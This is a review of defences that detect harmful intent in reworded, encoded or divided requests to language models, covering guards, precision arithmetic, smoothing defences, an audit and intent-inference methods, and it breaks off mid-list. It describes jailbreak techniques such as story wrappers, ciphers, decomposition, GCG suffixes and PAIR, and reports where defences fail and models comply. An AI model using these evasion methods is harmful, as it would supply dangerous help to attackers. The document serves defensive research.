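# Detecting harmful intent in reworded and divided user requests

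## What a classifier of harmful intent decides

Companies that offer large language models to the public try to stop them from helping with weapons, computer intrusion, fraud and other harm. They do this partly by training the models to refuse harmful requests. Many companies also run a guard, a separate classifier that labels a request, an answer or a conversation as safe or unsafe. The model that would write the answer is called the target model.

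Obviously harmful requests are easy for a guard to catch. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard for many languages, describes the difficulty as catching more harmful prompts without making legitimate uses unworkable. Attackers make this harder because they seldom need to ask for forbidden help in plain words. They can set the request inside a story, write it in code or ask for it piece by piece. To find the underlying request, defenders generate plainer versions of the text, decode it, read the answer as well as the question, or judge related requests together.

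A guard can read the user's request, the target model's answer, or the whole conversation. If it reads the request, it can stop it before any answer exists. Anthropic's earlier system paired a classifier for requests with one that read answers in isolation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer as the target model produces it, together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer full of agreed code words looks innocent without the messages that set up the code. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models' safeguards by the research organisation FAR.AI, also advises that filters take in the conversation history, since a user can spread harmful intent over several turns. Monitoring is called stateless if it judges each request alone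 and stateful if it judges each request together with earlier ones.

### Four things that people call intent

The word "intent" refers to at least four things in this literature, and a harmless example shows how they differ. Suppose a library's chatbot has one rule, which is that it must not reveal who stole the necklace in a certain detective novel.

The user's purpose is the reason for asking. A teacher writing a quiz and a boy hoping to spoil a book for his sister may type the same question.

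The underlying request is what the user would get from a full answer, stated plainly and without the framing used to ask for it. A reader who asks for a letter in which the detective tells an old friend how the case ended would get the thief's name, just as if he had asked for it directly.

How harmful a request sounds is a surface feature of its wording. For example, "I want to ruin this book for my sister. How many chapters does it have?" sounds hostile but doesn't ask for anything the rule protects.

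Finally, the classifier decides what new capability an answer would give the user. If the cover of the sequel already names the thief, the chatbot's answer adds almost nothing, though it still breaks the rule.

A guard receives only text, which often doesn't reveal the user's purpose. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people perceive refusals, pairs queries with a benign and a malicious scenario for the person asking. One query is about current travel restrictions for entering certain countries. A guard cannot distinguish the two scenarios from that query because its wording is the same in both.

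Wording can mislead a model even when the information requested is the same. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two such prompts about igniting a pyrotechnic material, one phrased like a technical exercise and the other more bluntly. OpenAI's o3 model answered the technical version in full and refused the blunt one. OpenAI then moved its policy on illicit behaviour towards what it calls meaningful facilitation, which is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. This is the capability sense of intent. Wording still matters under the new policy, because if a user openly declares a plan to do harm, the model should refuse even high-level information that it would give to anyone else. For their evaluation, Yuan and colleagues also sorted prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious using the prompt alone, and they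 concede that such labels can be "relatively subjective".

Timm and colleagues built the same distinction into their test data. One set of 180 attacker goals consists of technical requests that state no purpose and are harmful because of the information they ask for. Another 180 goals are less technical and make the harmful aim plain. For the technical set, they avoided requests that were harmful only because of a stated purpose, since an attacker can delete the purpose and ask the ordinary question that remains.

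*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) labels each conversation separately for intent, meaning an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and for content, meaning harmful material that actually appears. A conversation has intent without content when a user attempts harm and the model refuses. Content without intent can arise when a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread that turns out to be abusive. Which label a guard should act on depends on who runs it. The operator of a public chatbot may care only about content, while a company's security team may want a record of every attempt, including the failed ones.

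Even after the sense of intent is settled, someone has to define what counts as harm. Berlin and Swanda had one model, GPT-5.4, label 392 conversations under several definitions of the same categories. For non-violent crime, pairs of definitions disagreed on between 20.9% and 58.7% of conversations. Even when using the same detailed document, three human annotators failed to agree unanimously on the intent label in 30.1% of cases, compared with 8.4% for three language models. Some apparent errors by a guard are therefore disagreements about the rule.

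Most methods of detecting intent look for the underlying request, because a defender has the best chance of recovering that sense of intent from text. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) goes further by instructing its classifier to give the literal content first and then the "underlying purpose". The second answer is an inference about the user, and for the travel question it could only be a guess.

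### How requests hide

Three broad forms of concealment recur:

- A wrapper is framing around a request, such as a story, a role or a claimed purpose, that makes it look less harmful.
- An encoding changes the form of the text, for example through a cipher, altered spelling or an image, so that a filter no longer recognises it.
- Decomposition splits a task into requests that each look harmless, and the attacker combines the answers.

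In the library, the detective's letter is a wrapper, a question spelled backwards is an encoding, and asking whether each suspect is innocent, one after another, is decomposition.

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) used a finer classification in *Guarding the Guardrails*. They had 48 students attack an Italian language model and sorted the resulting 1,364 conversations using a taxonomy of seven families. Impersonation, persuasion and claims of special privilege are all wrappers in this report's sense, and obfuscation corresponds to encoding. Decomposition appears within a family they call cognitive overload. Real attacks mix these techniques freely. Timm and colleagues assembled theirs from 67 building blocks, which yield more than 100 million valid combinations even with at most one encoding or media conversion in each. They set this limit because chaining several tends to produce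 text that the target model cannot parse.

### Guided search

A rewording of a request is a different text meant to ask for the same thing. Attackers reword requests to hide intent, and defenders reword them to expose it. A view is any single form in which a guard receives a request: the original, a rewording, a decoded text or a transcription. Guided search means generating and scoring several views to find the one that shows the intent most clearly.

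Write $x$ for the request and $R(x) = \{x_1, \dots, x_k\}$ for its set of views, which normally includes $x$ itself. A scorer $s$ gives each view a number between 0 and 1, higher for more harmful. A rule $A$ combines the numbers, and the guard flags the request if the result reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$A\big(s(x_1), \dots, s(x_k)\big) \ge \tau.$$

The rule may take the maximum or the mean of the scores. It may also label each view harmful or harmless and use the majority label.

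The method of combining scores can change the decision. Suppose the letter from the detective scores 0.2 as written, a summary of what the letter must contain scores 0.4, and the bare question "Who stole the necklace?" scores 0.9. With a threshold of 0.6, the maximum flags the request. The mean is 0.5, so it doesn't flag the request, and neither does a majority vote, since only one of the three views passes the threshold. The maximum suits a search for one revealing view, while averages and votes make more sense when a defender expects most views to show the harmful intent.

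If the threshold stays the same, taking the maximum over more views also produces more false alarms for harmless users, because each view is another chance for one. If the scorer wrongly flags a harmless view with probability $q$, and its errors on different views are independent, then $k$ views produce a false alarm with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. At $q = 0.5\%$ and ten views, that is 4.9%. Errors on versions of the same text tend to coincide, so the true figure should be lower, but still higher than for a single view.

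### Measuring a guard

Evaluations often report four rates that are easy to confuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that obtain a harmful answer despite the defence. The defence success rate is the share that the defended system stops, so the two rates add up to 100% over the same attempts. The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the defended system refuses. The block rate is the share of inputs that the guard itself blocks, whatever the target model would have done with them.

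A defence can prevent every compliant answer even when the block rate is close to zero. When Timm and colleagues sent their chemical goals to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in plain words, the service rejected at most 2.8% of the requests before the model generated anything. The model itself refused the rest, giving no compliant answer to any of the 72 goals in ten tries each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also gave no compliant answers, but its service rejected every request before generation. Neither result measures over-refusal, which requires testing legitimate requests.

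Over-refusal deserves close attention because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a guard catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. A million requests then contain 100 harmful ones, of which the guard catches 95. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of roughly 5,095 flags, 95 are correct, or 1.9%. The share of flags that are correct is the guard's precision, and *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. With $p$ for the share of requests that are harmful, $c$ for the share of those that the guard catches, and $f$ for the share of harmless requests that it flags, it reads:

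$$\text{precision} = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}.$$

A better catch rate barely helps here, since even a guard that caught all 100 harmful requests would have a precision of 2%. At a given base rate, precision depends on the ratio of $c$ to $f$, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows for tools that predict violent crime. If one case in 100 is a true one, a flag is right at least half the time only when the tool is at least 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one. At one in 10,000, the required ratio is 9,999, while the guard in the example has a ratio of 190. To reach 9,999 with the same catch rate, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 10,500.

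Measurements on a related problem look much like this arithmetic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors for AI agents controlled by an attacker. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it would rank a random attack above a random non-attack about 88% of the time. With attacks at 2% of cases, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. At 0.1%, the calculated precision was 0.4%. Precision also depended on which harmless cases were included. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% with only ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% with only difficult ones. A guard's false-alarm rate on everyday questions about cooking or homework may therefore be far lower than its rate in real use, if its users include chemists and security engineers.

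How much harm a false flag does depends on what follows it. Cunningham and colleagues screen all traffic with a classifier that needs little compute and pass suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, so a flag at the first stage does not by itself lead to a refusal. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier generation. If one request in 10,000 had been harmful and the final system had caught every one, a fifth of its flags would have been correct. Under the same assumptions, less than 3% of the earlier system's flags would have been correct.

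### Recognising the plain request

This effort would be misplaced if models could not recognize which requests are harmful, so Timm and colleagues showed all 360 of their goals, plainly stated, to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They asked each model only to label the goal as harmful or harmless. The models labeled the goals harmful in 1,439 of 1,440 ratings. The exception was Grok 4.5's rating of one request about explosives.

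Plain requests also rarely succeeded. The testers tried each goal ten times with each model, and only 17 of the 1,440 pairs of goal and model produced even one compliant answer, 15 of them from Grok 4.5. The testers then disguised the same goals and counted a disguise as universal for a model if it succeeded on at least 75% of the goals in one domain, such as chemical or cyber threats. Among 1,000 randomly assembled disguises, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among 500 that an experienced tester put together, the counts were 385 and 231. No disguise in either set was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

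The goals stayed the same and only their presentation changed, so an inability to recognize plainly stated goals as harmful cannot be the main reason Grok and Gemini failed. It is more likely that the presentation concealed the goals. This is encouraging for guided search, because existing models are likely to label a request correctly if a defender can recover its plain form.

However, the labelling check is weaker than its near-perfect score suggests. Timm and colleagues counted a blocked or refused rating as "harmful", so for a heavily filtered service like Claude Fable 5 the score may partly reflect the filter. Every goal on the list was harmful, so a model that answered "harmful" every time would have scored 100%. The testers had also chosen the goals because they were unambiguous, so the result does not carry over to borderline requests.

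A target model can also recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. *HARC* (2026) examines the internal activity of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and finds that they represent "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" along directions that diverge in certain layers. It hypothesises that some attacks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present. Grok's behaviour would fit this account, since it labelled all 36 of the technical radiological and nuclear goals as harmful, yet answered seven of the undisguised requests at least once in ten tries. In these cases, a plainer version of the request would not have helped the target model, but it could still help a separate guard, whose only task is to apply the label.

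Checking a text for its underlying request goes back at least to Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*. They defined an "intent test" as a function that takes the full text passed to a model (the developer's instructions joined to the user's input) and reports whether it has an intent similar to that of a given malicious task. They expected such tests to help detect more generic jailbreaks, but judged intent detection "non-trivial" and left it out of their experiments. A later version of the paper instead used simple checks on the model's output, such as searching for a telltale string. Those checks agreed with human judges in only 462 of 800 cases (58%).

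## Voting over random changes to the wording

The first researchers to show a model several versions of a request changed the text at random, or reworded it without asking for the intent, and counted the verdicts. They did not try to find the most revealing version. This work dates from 2023 and early 2024, when much of the research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a target model to answer what it should refuse) concerned strings of gibberish. An automated search called GCG could find a string of characters that made a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it.

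### SmoothLLM and the majority vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that these strings are fragile. GCG suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, two open models. Randomly changing a tenth of the suffix's characters could reduce their success rate to below 1%.

A defender doesn't know whether a prompt contains such a suffix, or where. SmoothLLM therefore makes $N$ copies of the whole prompt and changes a set percentage of the characters in each, by inserting new ones, replacing scattered ones or replacing one continuous stretch. The target model $T$ answers every copy $x_j$, and a judge $J$ gives each answer a 1 if it is harmful and a 0 if it isn't. The vote is

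$$V = \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J\big(T(x_j)\big) > \frac{1}{2}\right],$$

which equals 1 when more than half of the answers are harmful. The system then returns one of the answers that agree with the vote. A tie goes to the defender.

Suppose that each copy independently stops the attack with probability $\alpha$. The defence success rate is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

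With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, the vote stops the attack 99.4% of the time, but with $\alpha = 0.3$ it succeeds only 15% of the time, half as often as a single altered copy would. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so extra copies can help the attacker.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derive a condition that covers every defence of this kind. The vote fails no more than a share $\delta$ of the time if

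$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

For ten copies and a 5% failure rate, the requirement is $\alpha \geq 0.887$. This is stricter than necessary, because the exact formula gives a 95% success rate at about $\alpha = 0.70$. Even at the lower value, each altered copy has to stop the attack well over half the time. How often it does depends on the attack and the target model, so the defender must measure it.

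Robey and colleagues obtained a value for $\alpha$ by assuming that a suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this and found that it rarely holds. On Llama 2, the attack success rate declined exponentially as they changed more characters, but it levelled off slightly above zero. They therefore let a share $\varepsilon$ of the sufficiently altered copies succeed anyway. Suppose that a prompt has $L$ characters, of which $\ell$ belong to the suffix, and that SmoothLLM replaces $r$ characters at random across the whole prompt. Write $H$ for the number of replacements that land in the suffix. Their bound is then

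$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[H \ge k], \qquad \Pr[H = i] = \binom{\ell}{i}\binom{L-\ell}{r-i}\Big/\binom{L}{r}.$$

(Robey and colleagues print the number of replacements in place of the first $\ell$, apparently a misprint.)

In one of Kumarappan and Mehrotra's examples, the prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100, and SmoothLLM replaces 24. They set $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, which means the attack fails at least 95% of the time when six or more suffix characters are replaced. At least six replacements fall in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so a single copy stops the attack with a probability of at least $0.95 \times 0.978$, or about 93%, and ten copies almost always stop it.

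This calculation assumes that the prompt has a separate, fragile part. The library visitor's request for the detective's letter to an old friend has no such part. The whole text is the disguise, and it stays readable after 24 typing errors. Breaking it takes more changes than SmoothLLM makes, so $H$ can never reach $k$ and the guaranteed value of $\alpha$ is zero.

### What the votes certify

So far $\alpha$, the probability that an altered copy leads to a refusal, has been known. A defender who receives a new prompt sees only the votes and has to estimate $\alpha$ from them. Suppose the target model refuses all five copies. If it refused only half of such copies on average, five refusals in a row would occur one time in 32, or 3.1%. A two-sided test at the 5% level allows 2.5% on each side, so the defender can't rule out that the true rate is one half or lower. Six refusals in a row would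 occur one time in 64, or 1.6%, which is rare enough to rule that out.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, state the general rule that a unanimous vote of $N$ copies puts a lower limit of $0.025^{1/N}$ on the refusal rate. The limit is 0.478 for five copies and 0.541 for six, so a unanimous vote needs at least six copies to certify a refusal rate above 0.5 at this level. (A one-sided test at 5% would need only five.) With ten copies, at least nine have to agree, because eight or more refusals would occur 5.5% of the time if each outcome were a coin toss.

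Voting can make attacks less successful even without a certified guarantee. Robey and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with two copies of each prompt, replacing a tenth of the characters in each copy. The success rate of GCG fell from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2 and from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna. With more than six copies, it fell below 1% on both models. They also designed an adaptive version of GCG, for an attacker who knows how the defence behaves and adjusts to it, and found it no stronger than the ordinary version.

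Readable disguises were harder to stop. In an attack called PAIR, one language model writes a fluent disguise and revises it based on the target model's replies. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

The random changes also have drawbacks for ordinary users, because the model must answer every prompt $N$ times and the text it answers is damaged. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%.

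Later tests by other researchers had similar results. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared guards and similar defences on the newer Llama-3-8B. SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG from 13% to 2%, but the mean attack success rate over all seven single-turn attacks was 14.1% with SmoothLLM and 14.2% without it. With two multi-turn attacks included, SmoothLLM had the highest mean of any defence tested, at 30.3%, compared with 23.7% for the undefended model.

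### Deleting text and checking what remains

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, also considered harmful requests with added text, but they deleted text instead of scrambling it. Their procedure, erase-and-check, removes the last token (a word or piece of a word) of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. It runs a safety filter on the original and every shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

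Suppose that someone asks the library's chatbot "Who stole the necklace?" and adds ten nonsense tokens. The tenth deletion leaves the bare question. If the filter catches the bare question, erase-and-check must catch the longer prompt, whatever the ten tokens are. Write $h(x) = 1$ when the filter flags a text, $EC(x) = 1$ when the whole procedure does, and $x+u$ for a request $x$ followed by an added string $u$. For harmful requests drawn from any distribution, the guarantee is

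$$\mathbb{E}\big[EC(x+u)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\big] \quad \text{for every } u \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens}.$$

To use this result, the defender only has to measure the filter on plain requests, which are the easy case for current models, and doesn't need to collect any attacks. Kumar and colleagues' filter based on Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier, caught all 120 test requests, although they came from the same dataset as its training examples.

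In guided search terms, erase-and-check takes the maximum score across views. This makes its guarantee possible, but more views also bring more false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues allowed deletions only from the end of the prompt, erase-and-check passed at least 97% of safe prompts with either the Llama 2 or the DistilBERT filter. The Llama 2 filter did worse when they allowed deletions anywhere, because there were more fragments to misclassify. DistilBERT was less affected because it was trained on fragments of safe prompts.

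The number of versions also grows quickly. If the added tokens can be scattered through the text, the procedure has to try every combination of up to $d$ deletions. With DistilBERT, the average time per prompt rose from a hundredth of a second with no deletions to 28 seconds with up to six.

ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts used in those tests. Erase-and-check did much worse in later comparisons on ordinary instructions. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) measured how often Vicuna's answers met the requirements in a set of benign instructions. The rate fell from 46.8% without a defence to 22.9% with erase-and-check, and they attribute such losses to false alarms. Lin and colleagues found a similar drop, from 38.1% to 19.3%. Both groups also found erase-and-check among the strongest defences against readable attacks,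 but a defence that refuses many prompts will stop many attacks without recognising them.

The guarantee covers only a harmful request that appears word for word in the prompt, with a limited amount of text added around or inside it. The visitor who asked for the detective's letter never wrote "Who stole the necklace?", so deleting text from the end of that request cannot produce the question.

### Voting over paraphrases and summaries

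Ji and colleagues wanted to keep the vote without damaging ordinary prompts. Their method, semantic smoothing, replaces random typing errors with seven kinds of rewriting that a language model can do: correcting spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. The target model answers each rewritten copy, and the majority decides, as in SmoothLLM. In the strongest version, a small trained network chooses the rewriting to suit each prompt. The network tended to choose summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling or tense changes for ordinary instructions.

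Vicuna met the requirements of benign instructions 46.8% of the time with no defense, 44.2% with the trained network, and only 18.7% with SmoothLLM using character replacement. PAIR prompts that had all succeeded against undefended Vicuna succeeded 20% of the time against Vicuna with the trained network. When the attacker ran PAIR directly against this defended model, the success rate was 34%, compared with 76% against the undefended one.

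These results come with no certificate. The method assumes, much as SmoothLLM does, that a disguise depends on its exact wording and that rephrasing will break it. Ji and colleagues also trained the network partly on GCG and PAIR prompts, so two of their three test attacks were of kinds used in training.

Lin and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2026, scrambling each copy and then having a model repair it by rewriting. When PAIR was run directly against the defended Vicuna, it succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 28% under semantic smoothing. Their "guaranteed" defence still depends on $\alpha$ being high enough. To connect $\alpha$ to the amount of scrambling, they assume that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to the share of text disrupted. That is plausible for gibberish attacks, which more noise is more likely to break, but there is little reason to expect it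 for attacks written as stories.

### The August 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues tested these assumptions using disguises without gibberish. They collected 100 prompts, including role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. They audited six defences: SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, semantic smoothing, self-denoised smoothing, a perplexity filter and a monitor for whole conversations. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the words, has the model fill the gaps and takes a vote. The perplexity filter flags text that a language model rates as improbable. They tested the monitor on multi-turn attacks.

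Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down how they expected each defence to behave if its assumption failed. SmoothLLM's vote would do about as well as no defence, or worse, erase-and-check would perform the same however much text it deleted, and every paraphrase would preserve the intent. Llama Guard 3 classified the answers, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for the single-turn tests by Pratap and colleagues.

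| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Semantic smoothing | Self-denoised smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 32 | 36 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 62.5 | 28 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 16.00 | 10.66 | 11.53 |

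None of the three defences above gave reliable protection. The rate with erase-and-check was 13.16% whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% (about 198 tokens) of the prompt. Pratap and colleagues had predicted this for prompts whose harmful meaning is spread throughout the text.

In 11 of the 30 pairs of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. Seven of those 11 involve the four models that refused every prompt when undefended, so their results could only stay the same or get worse. On the other two models, Phi-4 and Granite, six pairs improved and four got worse.

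Some of the increases can't come from the defences as their designers described them. Erase-and-check and the perplexity filter only block prompts and don't change the text that reaches the target model. Yet DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0 to 11% with erase-and-check, and Gemma's rose from 0 to 5% with the perplexity filter. Variation between runs or some detail of the auditors' implementation must explain these increases.

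Pratap and colleagues suggest a more plausible cause for the largest increase, from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 with SmoothLLM. Typing errors may leave the story intact but disturb the surface wording that triggers a refusal in a weakly trained model. They didn't test this, and the result ($p \approx 0.03$) is one of 30 comparisons, with no correction for multiple testing. The changes in the means for SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing are also small enough to be due to chance. The audit is therefore good evidence that these defences don't help against fluent disguises, but weaker evidence that they do harm.

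The attackers in the audit used publicly available prompts and didn't know which defence they faced, so an adaptive attacker might do better. Pratap and colleagues also didn't measure how often the defences refused legitimate requests.

The contrast with the earlier successes against PAIR is probably partly due to how the researchers chose their prompts. Ji and colleagues' fixed PAIR prompts came from a search against one undefended model and had all succeeded in that exact wording, so almost any change, or even a second try, might have made some of them fail. Prompts shared on public forums have usually worked for many users, often with small changes.

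### Why a paraphrase keeps the disguise

Semantic smoothing rewords a prompt with the aim of keeping its meaning, but in a role-play prompt, as Pratap and colleagues put it, "the attack is the meaning". An accurate paraphrase of the request for the detective's letter is still a request for that letter. If the first version gets past the target model, seven more like it often will too, in which case the vote will give the same wrong result.

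Ji and colleagues found in 2024 that paraphrasing can turn even gibberish into a wrapper for a request. They had Vicuna paraphrase 100 prompts that ended in GCG suffixes, which are strings of meaningless characters. The paraphrase dropped the suffix in 17 cases. In the other 83 it turned the suffix into a readable instruction, such as to use a cheerful tone, play a role or answer in computer code. The original suffixes seem to have had a similar effect on the target model's answers. People who saw one of those answers beside two such paraphrases picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

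Summaries did better than paraphrases because a summary has to leave something out. When the attacker ran PAIR directly against a defended Vicuna, it succeeded 64% of the time if the defence voted over paraphrases and 38% if it voted over summaries. But a model told only to shorten a text may keep the disguise. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the summary kept both the fictional role and the opening words that the attacker had dictated for the answer. To reduce the detective's letter to "Who stole the necklace?", the rewriter must be told to discard the letter and state what its reader would learn. Later defences give this instruction.

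## Asking a model to state the underlying intent

Another kind of defence uses a language model to state the user's underlying request. The model writes one hypothesis, such as "the user wants to know who stole the necklace", and the system uses it to help decide whether to answer. Because the system considers no other hypothesis, the defence depends on how accurate this one is and how the system uses it.

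### Intention Analysis

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, proposed an early version in January 2024. It needs no training and no separate guard, because the target model does all the work in two turns. In the first turn, the model receives the user's text with an instruction to identify its essential intention "with a focus on safety, ethics, and legality", and not to answer it yet. In the second, it receives that whole exchange and an instruction to answer the original request while keeping to its safety rules. Write $T$ for the target model, $x$ for the request, and $I_1$ and $I_2$ for the two instructions. The stated intention $z$ and the final answer $y$ are then

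$$z = T(I_1, x), \qquad y = T(I_1, x, z, I_2).$$

The original request $x$ appears in both turns, so the model still has the full disguised wording in its input when it writes the answer. The model must also judge the stated intention itself, because no separate component does so. Even if the library's chatbot correctly states that the visitor wants the thief's name, it must still use that statement when deciding how to respond.

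Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, from ChatGLM-6B to GPT-3.5, on up to five sets of attacks, including role-play prompts from online communities, nested fiction and GCG suffixes. On Vicuna-7B, asking the model to state the underlying intent reduced the mean attack success rate from 79.0% to 2.9% and increased the time per request from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds. With SmoothLLM, the rate was 54.2% and each request took 102.7 seconds. For most of the attack sets, however, the researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the figures measure refusals more directly than harm.

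A variant that uses less compute puts both steps into one instruction. On one set of attacks, it did as well as the two-turn version on Vicuna-13B, where about 1% of attacks succeeded. On the weaker ChatGLM-6B, 39.0% succeeded, compared with 6.1% for the two-turn version and 45.8% with no defence.

Stating the intent correctly did not guarantee a refusal. MPT-30B identified the hidden request almost every time but still gave harmful answers to 19% of the attacks, while Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the same attacks. *HARC* found the same gap between recognising harm and refusing it inside other models.

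Zhang and colleagues also replaced every stated intention with a placeholder or with random tokens, and the attack success rate on the role-play prompts still stayed below 10%. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something other than the stated intention, perhaps the two-turn format or the second safety instruction. However, neither replacement reproduced the error an attacker would try to cause, which is a believable, innocent reading of the request.

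*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested Intention Analysis on newer models. With the two-turn version, 1.0% of GCG attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B. The rate was 9.3% for AutoDAN, which searches automatically for readable disguises, and 10.3% for an attack that mixes harmful and harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, the three rates were 2.7%, 12.0% and 13.3%. The one-turn version let through as many as 24.3% of one kind of attack on that model.

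They attribute the failures to the analysis step. The instruction to analyse a request reaches the model together with the attacker's instructions, which can override it. In one of their cases, the model stated the intention correctly in the first turn but then wrote the forbidden text below it, and refused only in the second turn. An operator could contain that leak by hiding the first turn from the user, but the one-turn variant has no separate analysis turn to hide.

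### Training a model to infer intent

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) argues that Intention Analysis relies too much on a model's existing ability. Its method, Intent-FT, trains the target model to work out the intention behind a request before answering.

The training set starts with 100 pairs, each with a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it. A teacher model receives both and writes an explanation of how the disguised text leads to the plain request, along with a safe answer. The target model then learns to produce that explanation and answer from the disguised text alone. In the library example, the teacher would receive the request for the detective's letter together with "Who stole the necklace?" and write that a full letter would name the thief.

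Yeo and colleagues add five harmless requests for each harmful one, with short statements of their intentions. The statements omit explicit labels such as "harmful" because a wrong label could lead directly to a wrong refusal. In use, the system follows every request with a marker that makes the model begin its reply by stating the request's intention.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 100 harmful requests. The attacks were PAIR, DeepInception (a fixed template of nested fiction), and a suffix search that combines a handwritten template with an automatically chosen ending.

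| Model | Attack | No defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| | DeepInception | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| | Suffix search | 90 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 99 | 89 | 22 |
| | DeepInception | 63 | 0 | 6 |
| | Suffix search | 99 | 92 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98 | 60 | 40 |
| | DeepInception | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| | Suffix search | 63 | 48 | 0 |

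Intention Analysis stopped the fixed-template attack almost every time but did much worse against the two attacks that search. Intent-FT did better against both, but its rates depend on a strict definition of success, under which an attack counted only if a judge model scored the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. In the suffix search on Qwen, 49% of the answers scored 10 and the mean was 7.5, so the rest must have averaged about 5. Many of the attacks counted as failures probably still produced some harmful material.

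The training changed other abilities only slightly. On grade-school mathematics, Llama lost 2.2 percentage points with Intent-FT and 6.0 with Intention Analysis, while Qwen gained 1.9 with Intent-FT. Yeo and colleagues measured over-refusal on 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words. Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused fewer of these after the training.

Further tests suggest that the content of the stated intention matters more here than it did in Intention Analysis. Yeo and colleagues reran PAIR prompts that had already succeeded against the untrained models, adding intentions written by the trained ones. Far fewer succeeded against Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, though Qwen improved less. A model trained to state intentions only for harmless requests remained easy to attack, while about 60 disguised harmful examples were enough for strong protection.

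### Distilling the request and testing it

In both of these methods, the target model still has the disguise in front of it when it decides whether to refuse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAID*, have it judge a plain version separately. Their method works in three steps:

1. The target model reduces the request to a one-sentence goal. The instruction tells it to ignore stories, examples, formatting and indirect phrasing, and doesn't suggest that the request may be harmful. If the text is longer than 500 tokens, the system splits it and distils each segment.
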